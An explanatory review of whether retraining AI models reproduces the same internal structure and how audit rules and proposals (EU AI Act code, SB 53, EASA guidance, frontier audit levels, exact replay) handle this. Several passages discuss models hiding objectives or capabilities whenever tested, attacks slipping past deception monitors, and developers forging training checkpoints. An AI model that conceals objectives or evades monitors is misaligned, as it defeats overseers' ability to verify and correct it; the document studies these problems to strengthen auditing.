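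In Pythia, the starting weights also had an effect that lasted through all of pre-training. Models with the same starting weights passed traits on more strongly than models with different ones, even though they were trained on the text in a different order. This fits the earlier suspicion that starting weights keep an indirect influence after weight decay has erased most of their direct contribution. In OLMo, however, models that shared only their starting weights passed traits on no more strongly than models that shared nothing, perhaps because training on different text makes two models diverge more than changing the order of the same text does.

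Part of the signal was simply how often each number came first in the teacher's lists. Tang and colleagues measured these frequencies, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies. Students trained on the new lists still showed 40% to 92% of the original transfer within one model in Pythia, and 5% to 36% in OLMo. Nothing in ordinary text obviously links the frequency of particular numbers to a liking for elephants, so the link is probably an accident of how one network came to use the same weights for both.

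These experiments measure how preferences pass between models rather than comparing internal directions, and the preferences were for harmless things such as animals. Still, Tang and colleagues' study is unusual in varying pre-training, which was practical because other researchers had already trained and released the models. The comparisons of refusal and misalignment directions all used models derived from one pre-trained network. The closest evidence from separately pre-trained seeds is McCann's test of steering vectors for sentiment, names and numbers in Pythia, which used no rotation and did not involve refusal.

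The public Pythia seeds would allow a more direct test. Researchers could fine-tune each of them on the same examples of refusal, estimate a refusal direction in each, and compare the directions before and after rotating one model's space onto another's. They would need several fine-tuning runs per seed to separate the effect of pre-training from that of fine-tuning. The largest of these models has only 410 million weights, so it may be too small to learn refusal the way current assistants do.

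## What audit rules ask for today

None of the main laws and standards for advanced AI requires a developer to show that a second training run would produce the same internal structure. The EU's rules call for developers to describe how they trained a model, and the rules allow evaluators to look inside it where appropriate. European aviation guidance comes closest to addressing other runs, but the evidence it describes concerns a network's errors rather than its internals.

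### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

Article 53 of the AI Act requires nearly all developers of general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, to produce technical documentation. For the few most advanced models, which the Act classes as having systemic risk, Article 55 also requires developers to assess and reduce risk.

Under Annex XI, a developer's documentation must describe the training process and give the reasons for its main design choices. According to the text reproduced by the German data-protection consultancy DATUREX, it must also include the computing power, the training time and "other relevant details related to the training". A regulator could perhaps read that phrase to include the random seed, but the annex doesn't mention seeds or repeated runs.

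Developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025, which the European Commission describes as adequate for this purpose (*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed all of it, and xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission's AI Office could enforce the underlying rules from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for older ones, according to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025).

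The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires a report to the AI Office before a model goes on the market, including a high-level description of the training method and data. The chapter also requires "reproducibility", but only of model evaluations, which means repeating a test on one finished model. Larsen's tests of refusal showed that even this can be hard.

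The chapter allows for internal evidence. Evaluation teams should get access to a model's activations and gradients "as appropriate", and independent external evaluators should get adequate access on the same terms. The chapter gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks and methods. Evaluators should also minimise the risk that the model deceives them, for example by hiding its capabilities. The chapter does not specify what they should look for in the activations, and a developer could argue that a given evaluation did not need access to them.

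The code lets a developer treat a new model, including a retrained one, as "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed if three conditions hold. The developer must not foresee a materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must score no higher on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from negligible or minor differences. It must also have no known difference in features such as architecture, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially. A model that qualifies does not need an independent external evaluation.

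This is the closest the EU rules come to comparing two runs, and a model retrained with a new seed would probably pass, because two runs of one recipe share their architecture and safeguards and usually have similar benchmark scores. Yang and Park's networks also had similar training losses, yet they responded very differently to the same fine-tuning. The condition about known differences gives developers little reason to look for unknown ones, although the code requires a wider safety margin when information is missing.

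### California's SB 53 and management standards

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of September 2025, relies more on developers' own reports. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents. The law does not require them to supply evidence about a model's internals or to train a model twice.

An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have gone further, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that the bill would have required third-party safety determinations and a way to shut models down. In their view, SB 53 kept the claims about catastrophic risk but dropped the means of checking them.

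The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, such as who is responsible for risks and how staff document them. A company could meet it without anyone examining a model's activations.

### Aviation guidance and medical devices

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, or EASA, has published guidance for companies that want approval for machine learning in aircraft or air traffic management. Issue 02 of its concept paper, from March 2024, contains three objectives that bear on repeated training:

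| Objective | What the applicant should provide | Source of variation |
|---|---|---|
| LM-07-SL | "evidence of the reproducibility of the model training process" | Mainly the choice of training examples |
| LM-11 | "an analysis on the stability of the learning algorithms" | Changed, noisy or mislabelled training data, and possibly random starting weights, the optimiser and its settings |
| LM-12 | Verification of "the stability of the trained model" | Disturbed inputs in operation, such as sensor noise |

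LM-07-SL applies to supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples. It treats reproducibility as low variance, meaning a network's errors should not change much when the training sample changes. EASA suggests estimating the variance by training on different parts of the data or on random resamples of it.

Only LM-11 mentions random starting weights, in a compliance note under which applicants "may" consider them. It sets no measure of stability and no pass mark, so much depends on what an applicant chooses to compare. Summers and Dinneen's image classifiers, for example, would look stable by overall accuracy but much less stable by their answers to individual pictures, and neither measure describes their internal structure.

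EASA also recommends regularisation as a typical way to reduce variance, but says it may be unnecessary when there is far more data than weights. That exception is sensible for errors but can fail for internal geometry. In the linear autoencoders studied by Shi and colleagues, unregularised runs disagreed on the distances between inputs however much data they had, whereas runs with weight decay agreed.

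The guidance is likely to influence binding rules. EASA's terms of reference for its AI rulemaking name Issue 02 as the basis. The agency proposed detailed specifications in November 2025 (EASA, 2026). In June 2026 it released a draft Issue 03 for comment, which it says extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that may operate with no human present.

Medical regulators deal with retraining more directly, because manufacturers often want to update a device with new patient data. In the United States, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will retrain and test the model, and how it will judge the effects on benefit and risk. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release updates that follow it without applying again each time. A retrained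 model only has to perform safely and well enough, so its internals can differ completely from the previous version's.

Both precedents suit systems with a narrow task. A developer can define what counts as an error in finding a runway or reading a scan, and test for it directly. Hidden objectives are harder to test for because one might affect a model's behavior only in circumstances nobody thought to test.

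### What behavioural tests cannot verify

Seth and Sankarapu argue that current laws call for evidence about such properties without giving anyone the means to produce it. They rank access to a model on a scale that runs from seeing only its outputs to full access to its weights and beyond. The "audit gap" is their term for the distance on this scale between the access needed to produce the evidence a rule calls for and the access independent verifiers normally get. They reviewed 21 laws, voluntary frameworks and other instruments, and found no full match between the two in any of their seven main cases. They checked only four of the 21 against the primary text, but these included Article 55 and SB 53.

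Their central argument is that a model that hides an objective whenever someone tests it leaves the same record as a model that never had one. Bayes' rule makes the consequence clear:

odds of a hidden objective after testing = odds before testing × P(clean record, if there is one) / P(clean record, if there is none)

If concealment is perfect, a model with a hidden objective is as likely to pass the tests as one without, so passing doesn't change the odds that a model has one. If a model with a hidden objective reveals it in 1% of tests, independently each time, and other models never appear to have one, then 300 clean tests multiply those odds by 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05. Behavioural tests can therefore provide substantial evidence when concealment is imperfect. But a model that recognises tests may hide its objective in all of them, in which case the tests are not independent.

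Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower questions, such as whether a model has a particular capability. For the harder ones, they propose a voluntary pilot that adds three kinds of internal evidence. If a developer claims that its model refuses to help make biological weapons, for example, it would supply:

- a linear probe that detects from the model's activations whether a prompt calls for refusal
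- an activation-patching result, which identifies components whose removal makes the model refuse much less often
- a comparison from before and after safety training, showing that the probe's direction or the circuit emerged during that training

An outside body would set minimum thresholds in advance. The probe would need at least a 95% chance of scoring a random positive case above a random negative one. Removing the components would have to change the refusal rate by at least 1.5 standard deviations. A verifier would then rerun the developer's published code inside a secure enclave, a protected computing environment that keeps the weights and training data sealed. The verifier would publish the outcome even if the evidence failed to reproduce.

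Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. They consider probes and smaller-scale patching feasible today for models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Full patching on models with 405 billion or more weights is still a goal, as is any comparison that needs the model from before safety training.

The before-and-after comparison would help with a problem in Maruyama and Pace's work, where a probe scored well on a model that had barely begun training. A verifier who saw the early score would know that the probe's success owed little to safety training. But the requirement could also reject sound models. Nadaf found that a subspace tied to misaligned answers existed before the fine-tuning that used it, and a refusal direction from a base model can still work after fine-tuning. A model that refuses reliably using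 a direction from pre-training would fail the test as written.

Seth and Sankarapu start from claims that something is absent, such as a hidden objective, but the pilot accepts only claims that a verifier can decide on a set of test cases, such as reliable refusal. They also raise the objection that a probe or circuit might reproduce perfectly without capturing the mechanism that matters for safety. They answer that three independent lines of evidence are harder to fake than one, but recognise the risk that a developer could train a model to satisfy all three.

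Most importantly for retraining, "reproduce" in the pilot means running an analysis again on the same weights, and the comparison over time covers two stages of one training run. A model could therefore meet every threshold even if training with another seed would have produced a model that met none.

### Levels of assurance for frontier audits

The most detailed plan for outside scrutiny of AI companies is Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They propose that independent auditors examine the company as well as its models, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes decisions about safety. The plan has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), and each gives more confidence in an audit's conclusions than the one before:

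| Level | Duration | Typical access | Estimated cost | Expected readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an online interface, and some internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Possible now |
| AAL-2 | At least months | Partial access to internals, samples of training logs, and staff interviews | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
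| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access to all models and training data | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | The same, with tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The costs are rough guesses, and Brundage and colleagues assumed that large investments would begin soon when they estimated the dates for the top two levels. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

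An AAL-2 auditor reruns a sample of the company's own evaluations and checks that the audited model is the one customers use. At AAL-3, auditors also do extensive interpretability research. No level requires a second training run, so even the most thorough examination of a model's internals would cover only one set of weights.

Under the scheme Brundage and colleagues describe, an AAL-3 certificate expires when something material changes, and auditors have to look again. If they examine every new model from scratch, they do not need to assume that it resembles the last one, but they do have to repeat the search. This would take much less work if they could rely on finding the same structure in the same form.

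### Exact replay

AAL-3 also includes records with "cryptographic provenance", and Brundage and colleagues give "proof of training" as an example. Proof of training is meant to show that a given set of weights came from the run the developer declared. The most direct way to show this is to replay the run, or parts of it, exactly.

The developer first has to make every training step repeatable bit for bit, as Donaghy and colleagues did for their language model. General-purpose routines that fix the order of additions are often slower than ordinary ones, so repeatability can make training more expensive.

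During the run, the developer saves regular checkpoints, each containing the weights, the optimiser state and the position in the data. It also publishes a cryptographic hash of each checkpoint, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file. Once the hashes are public, an auditor picks random segments of the run, loads the checkpoint at the start of each, repeats the training steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The auditor can generate the initial weights from the declared seed.

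Checking a sample is cheaper than repeating the whole run, but it can miss a short deception. The chance of missing it is roughly

(1 − share of segments rechecked)^(number of false segments)

Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and ten of them are false. An auditor who rechecks 5% of the segments will miss all ten about 60% of the time. To reduce that chance to 5%, the auditor has to recheck about 26% of the segments, which takes roughly a quarter of the original computation. A developer might need only one false segment, in which it secretly fine-tunes the model before returning to the declared procedure. To have a 95% chance of catching that segment, the auditor has to repeat 95% of the run.

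Storing checkpoints adds to the cost. With the common Adam optimiser, a checkpoint holds each weight and two running averages for it, which together take 12 bytes as 32-bit numbers. A thousand checkpoints of Donaghy and colleagues' 1.6-billion-weight model would fill about 19 terabytes, and a thousand checkpoints of a trillion-weight model would fill 12,000 terabytes.

If the auditor's hardware rounds numbers differently, the weights will not match exactly even when the developer is honest. The auditor then has to allow some mismatch and keep the segments short, because Summers and Dinneen showed how quickly tiny differences can grow. Any allowance gives a dishonest developer some room to forge checkpoints.

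Replay requires access to the training data and the weights, which companies guard closely. Secure enclaves could protect them, but Brundage and colleagues report that a trial of enclaves for AI evaluations, involving Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, covered only small systems that were not in production. Another option is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the declared computation took place and reveals nothing about the data. Producing one takes far more computing power than the training itself.

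A complete replay is strong evidence of provenance. It shows that the weights follow from the declared data, code and seed, so the developer cannot have added secret training data or an undisclosed round of fine-tuning. It does not show that the declared data were harmless or that the resulting model is safe. If a hidden objective arose by chance during the original run, it would arise again in the replay.

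A replay also gives no information about other seeds. An exact replay of either of the two failed PolyPythias runs would have reproduced the failure without showing that the other eight seeds at that size had trained normally. A developer could also train ten models, release the one that did best in its tests, and honestly pass a replay. An auditor could prevent this selection by choosing the seed, but the result would still be a single run.

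## What a reproducibility requirement would have to specify

A rule that every training run must produce "the same structure" would have to specify which structure it covers, what counts as the same, and which runs to compare. Each of these choices can change whether the runs pass.

### When two trained models count as the same

In *Model identity in machine learning is a convention, not a property*, Glukhov (2026) argues that neither behaviour nor internal structure settles whether two trained models are the same system. Two models can agree on every tested input and differ on the next one, so behavioural tests can show that models differ but never that they are identical. Internal structure does not settle the question because many sets of weights compute the same function. A definition based on the training process would still need a rule for when two runs produce the same system.

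Glukhov would keep such comparisons but have people state the basis for them. A claim based on behaviour should specify the range of inputs and the allowed difference. A claim based on structure needs a "gauge fix", a convention that picks one representative from all the weight settings that compute the same function. A retrained model could then count as an update under a behavioural tolerance and as a new model under a structural one. Glukhov points out that the EU AI Act already requires the "identification and traceability of the AI system", which presupposes some convention of this kind.

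Behavioural tests cannot prove that two models agree on every input, but they can provide statistical evidence of how often the models agree. If two models agree on 10,000 randomly drawn inputs, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than about 0.03% of inputs drawn the same way. This bound does not protect against an attacker who searches for the exceptions, or against a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

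For small networks, a gauge fix could be a clean-up procedure. In the earlier networks for |x|, an auditor could merge duplicate neurons, delete cancelling pairs and rescale the rest, which would always leave ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). Yamins and Nayebi prove that, under their conditions for a minimal network, the symmetries in Theiss and colleagues' catalogue lead back to a single list of neurons, up to order and scale. The conditions matter because, as Theiss and colleagues note, several networks of the smallest width can compute the same function even when reordering and rescaling cannot turn one into another. The result also covers only networks that compute exactly the same function, and networks from two training runs almost never do.

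### Choosing the structure and the pass mark

The rule should follow from what the auditor wants to do with the structure. Suppose a developer has a monitor that reads a model's activations and detects requests the model should refuse, and wants to reuse it after retraining. One possible rule would be:

| Component | Example |
|---|---|
| Structure | The direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones |
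| Level of agreement | The same direction after one rotation, fitted on ordinary text |
| Measure | The chance that the old monitor scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one in the new model |
| Tolerance | At least 95%, and at most two percentage points below a monitor trained on the new model |
| Repeated stage | Pre-training and safety training |
| Number of runs | 29 new runs, all of which must pass |

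A claim about how the model decides to refuse would need a different rule, because two models could share this direction but use it differently.

The measure also has to suit the changes a developer is allowed to make. Shi and colleagues studied contrastive learning, which trains a network to place related inputs, such as two crops of one photograph, close together. In a simplified model with unlimited data, they proved that two common objectives learn the same order of distances but not the same distances. If the first objective gives a squared distance D, the second gives

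2 × (1 − e^(−D/2t))

where t is a setting called the temperature. With t = 0.5, squared distances of 1 and 2 become about 1.26 and 1.73. The farther pair is still farther, but no longer by a factor of two.

Even agreement on the order of distances took a lot of data. With 2²⁸ training examples (about 270 million), the two objectives ordered the distances among eight test inputs identically in none of 96 pairs of runs. With 2³⁴ examples (about 17 billion), they did so in 94 of 96 pairs. The distances themselves still differed after rescaling, even with far more data, so a strict test of distances would reject this change of objective however much data the developer used.

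A tolerance needs a ceiling and a floor. The ceiling is the agreement between two analyses of the same unchanged model. If refusal directions computed from two sets of prompts in one model have a similarity of 0.85, that model would fail a comparison with itself at a pass mark of 0.9. The floor is the agreement between models that should not match, such as a trained model and one with random weights.

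The rule should also specify the kind of statistical test to use. *Same Model, Different People* (2026), a study of whether fairness audits reproduce under different numerical settings, defined six meanings of "not reproduced" before any run. Three concern verdicts on the gap between groups: whether it exceeds 0.05, whether it is statistically significant, and whether an equivalence test places it within 0.05 of zero.

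The same tests can give conflicting results for retrained models. Suppose one model refuses 80 of 100 harmful prompts and a retrained one refuses 84 of another 100. The gap of four percentage points is within a tolerance of five and is not statistically significant. But the 90% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −5 to +13 points, which extends beyond the tolerance, so the equivalence test fails. At the same refusal rates, passing it would take about 8,000 prompts per model. A rule that accepts any statistically insignificant difference would reward developers for testing less.

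### How many runs

Suppose a training procedure produces the structure with probability p. If the runs are independent, all n of them show it with probability pⁿ. Any p that makes this less than 5% is hard to reconcile with a perfect record, so the 95% lower confidence bound is

p = 0.05^(1/n)

The last column of the table shows how often a procedure that really produces the structure 95% of the time would achieve a perfect record:

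| Runs, all showing the structure | 95% lower bound on p | Chance of a perfect record if p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 | 90% |
| 5 | 0.55 | 77% |
| 10 | 0.74 | 60% |
| 29 | 0.90 | 23% |
| 59 | 0.95 | 5% |

Five successful runs out of five are compatible with a procedure that fails almost half the time. But a rule that required 29 successes out of 29 would reject a procedure that succeeds 95% of the time in about three out of four cases. Allowing one failure would reject such a procedure less often, but it raises the number of runs needed for a lower bound of 0.90 on the success rate from 29 to 46.

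Errors in the analysis have the same effect as failures in training. If every run contained the structure but the auditor's method missed it 5% of the time, the chance of finding it in all 29 runs would again be only 23%.

Shi and colleagues' rule for reliable agreement requires 58 runs because it compares 29 separate pairs. An auditor who only wants to know whether new runs match the deployed model could compare 29 new runs with that one model. Eight runs form 28 pairs, but these comparisons are not independent, because a single unusual run would affect seven of them.

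All these figures assume that the developer reports every run. If the structure appears in 75% of runs, a developer who trains 40 models can expect about 30 successes and could present 29 of them as a perfect record. The auditor should choose the seeds, or have the developer register them before training starts.

### What repeating pre-training would cost

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. About $500 million of this went to the final training runs of released models. Doing each of those runs 29 times would have added about $14 billion, nearly three times the $5 billion total.

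Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, a chart based on Epoch AI's data up to July 2026, shows that the cost of the most expensive training run has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023. In an older forecast, Epoch AI expected the largest runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027. At $1 billion each, 29 runs for a single model would cost $29 billion.

Requiring one extra run is more realistic. By the 2024 estimate, repeating every final run once would have raised OpenAI's research computing bill by about 10%. Finding a structure in both runs would guarantee little, since the lower bound on the share of runs that contain it would be only 0.22, but a failure would show that the structure does not appear in every run. If it appears in only half of all runs, a second run has an even chance of revealing this.

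### Cheaper substitutes

A developer could pre-train one base model and repeat only the fine-tuning, which usually takes far less computing. The resulting models share their axes and attention heads, so they are also easier to compare. This is the right test if the developer plans to build the next version from the same base.

Success in 29 fine-tuning runs from one base is little evidence about a new base. Suppose a structure depends entirely on pre-training, and 60% of pre-training seeds produce it. If the original base came from one of those seeds, all 29 runs would succeed, but a new base would still have a 40% chance of lacking the structure. This risk is real, since the response of Yang and Park's networks to the same fine-tuning depended heavily on the pre-training seed.

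Smaller replicas repeat the whole procedure on a reduced scale. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the amount of text, so a model with a hundredth of the weights and a hundredth of the text needs about a ten-thousandth as much compute. Training 59 of them would take less than 1% of the compute used for the full run.

A result from small models may not apply to the full model. In the Pythia family, larger models agreed more closely in their outputs, but the only two failed runs were also at the largest size. Small models may also be unable to deceive or to recognise a test, so the structure could be missing for reasons unrelated to the seed. Repeating the experiment at several sizes would at least show whether agreement rises or falls with scale.

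The least demanding option is to repeat the analysis of one finished model. Mahale (2026) did this in *Explanation Multiplicity* for a small GPT-2 model on the "John and Mary" task. Mahale varied seven choices in the circuit search, such as how to disable a component and how to score the result, and took every option from published code. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement like one a developer might file with a regulator, which named the main layers involved and the circuit's size.

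Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) described a large circuit mainly in the early layers, and the second most common (28.5%) described a small one mainly in the late layers. Requiring everyone to use the same scoring metric reduced the disagreement only to 59.4%. Much of the remaining disagreement came from circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and asked only which layers they were in, disagreement fell to 27.1%.

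For a sequence-copying task, Bayat Makou and colleagues concluded that searches had found different descriptions of one mechanism. That explanation fits Mahale's circuits less well, because they also succeeded on different examples, with agreement barely above chance (a kappa of 0.015). Mahale's results cover one model and one task. More than half of the combinations produced no circuit, and a single scoring metric accounted for 52% of those that did, so the exact percentages depend on an uneven sample.

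Mahale proposes that a developer should list all the defensible ways to do an analysis and file a claim only if

share of analyses that support the claim ≥ 1 − α

where α is a tolerance set in advance. Even with α = 0.2, the GPT-2 claim fails by a wide margin. The rule has the advantage that a regulator does not have to decide which analysis is correct. It is also looser than it looks. If eight of ten analyses support one claim and the other two support another, the claim passes at α = 0.2, but two randomly chosen analyses still disagree about 36% of the time.

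Repeating the analysis on a single training run shows how much disagreement to expect from the method alone, but it cannot replace other training runs because it gives no information about them.

### Proposals for auditable interpretability

Mahale's rule measures disagreement between methods, while *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to reduce it. The paper calls for a public platform where researchers post replications, negative results and criticisms, and gradually turn them into guidelines. Its example is the series of conflicting explanations of networks that combine permutations. It also calls for software that records which evidence each claim depends on and warns everyone who relies on a claim when one of its assumptions fails.

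Under their starting guidelines, researchers should run a method on a randomised model as a control, test circuits with several kinds of prompt, and follow up probes with interventions. Lan and colleagues compare such guidelines to MIAME, a biology standard listing the minimum information researchers must report about a gene-expression experiment. A similar standard for retraining could require researchers to report every seed, every failed run and the analysis settings they fixed beforehand.

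Some researchers worry that standards would restrict a young field. Lan and colleagues answer that the rules should be minimal and open to revision, and that nobody should trust an audit system until it has been tested in practice. Exhaustive tests become prohibitively expensive for the largest models, a problem they do not claim to have solved.

Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, come closer to a requirement about retraining. They want certification bodies to apply standard interventions to each version of a model and confirm that its circuits behave consistently. An auditor might, for example, disable the components linked to refusal in both versions and check that refusals fall by a similar amount. The test compares what the components do, so they don't need to be in the same place in both versions.

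Sengupta and colleagues also recommend designing models to be inspectable, with separate modules, sparse connections and built-in logs of internal activity. A module in a fixed place would make versions easier to compare, although the network could still learn to do the important computation elsewhere. Their proposal outlines a test, but they offer no experiments and don't specify how much versions can differ and still count as "consistent".

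### The case for a requirement

The strongest reason to require reproducibility is that a finding in one model may be an accident of that training run. Retraining the model even a few times would expose findings that appear in only a minority of runs, before auditors built a standard around them.

Reproducible structure would also reduce the work of monitoring new model versions. A monitor for deception needs labelled examples of deceptive behaviour, which are hard to obtain and may be unrealistic. Instead of collecting new examples for each version, a developer could run ordinary text through the old and new models, fit a rotation and apply it to the monitor's direction. Murphy and Brostow moved word directions between language models, which makes this plausible, but nobody has shown that it works for deception monitors across pre-training seeds.

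A requirement would also produce useful information about bad outcomes. A developer who trains 29 small replicas and finds a dangerous tendency in two of them has learned that it appears in some training runs but not others, which inspecting a single model could not reveal.

### Objections and replies

Users interact with one set of weights, and a safeguard could appear in all 29 other models but be missing from the deployed one. This is a good reason never to accept reproducibility in place of direct inspection. But inspectors also need to know what to look for and whether their methods work. They usually learn this from other models, and repeated runs test what they have learned.

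Harmful structure can be reproducible too. A reward that favours deception could produce deceptive structure in every run, and those runs would still satisfy a general requirement for similar internals. The requirement should therefore specify a particular safeguard and a test of what it does. If a harmful structure recurs, researchers can study it in replicas and prepare a monitor for it. Its absence from a sample is limited evidence, because 29 runs without it are compatible with a 10% chance that the next run will contain it.

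A more serious problem is that developers could train their models to pass. For example, a developer could raise a similarity score by training a new model to copy the old one's representations, as Yang and Park did with their weak networks.

Seth and Sankarapu would ask for several kinds of evidence and fix the computing budget for each audit in advance, at perhaps one day on a single high-end chip. The fixed budget stops verifiers from searching until they find a failure and developers from demanding endless further tests. Auditors could add measures they do not disclose before training ends. Gaming would still be possible. Seth and Sankarapu say that if internal evidence cannot be made reproducible, regulators should narrow the safety claims they ask developers to support.

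Uniform models may also share weaknesses. Suppose two models each have a monitor, and an attack gets past each monitor 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the attack gets past both only 1% of the time, but if they have the same cause, this could rise to 10%. Seth and Sankarapu add that the methods used to audit a refusal circuit could help an attacker find and disable it, and a circuit that recurs in a predictable form would be an easier target.

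However, millions of people often already use the same version of a model, so variation between seeds protects few of them. Models trained on similar data are also likely to share weaknesses even if their seeds differ. The objection matters most when a developer uses several models to check one another. A rule could exempt those models or require them to differ.

### Whether to mandate weight decay

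A regulator might prefer to mandate a training method that makes runs agree, to avoid the cost of repeated runs. Weight decay is the obvious candidate because, in Shi and colleagues' image classifiers, it removed the linear readouts' excess mismatch in distances.

Some of this benefit is available without changing training. For each classifier, Shi and colleagues calculated a "balanced" readout that gives the same outputs but shares the scale evenly between its two weight matrices. An auditor could convert every model to this form before comparing them, which would be a gauge fix in Glukhov's sense. This conversion is not always enough, because readouts trained without weight decay by a close approximation of gradient flow, from balanced or small starting weights, still had an excess mismatch of about three standard deviations in their balanced form.

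Requiring weight decay would still leave the larger differences between training runs in place. Weight decay does not determine which of the two families of XOR solutions a network learns, because both have equally small weights, or which frequencies it uses for modular addition. It also does not determine the axes of a representation, because a rotation leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged. Auditors would therefore have to align two models' representations before moving a monitor from one to the other.

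A mandate would also be difficult to word. Many developers already use weight decay, so a rule that only required it would change little. A rule that set its strength would also have to cover the step size and batch size, because gradient noise and weight decay together determine the geometry. Weight decay that is too strong could remove structure that varies little across the training data, as it does in linear autoencoders. A safeguard that is active only on rare requests might be among the first structures removed. A regulator would do better to have developers disclose these settings and to test whether the safeguard recurs in replicas trained with them.
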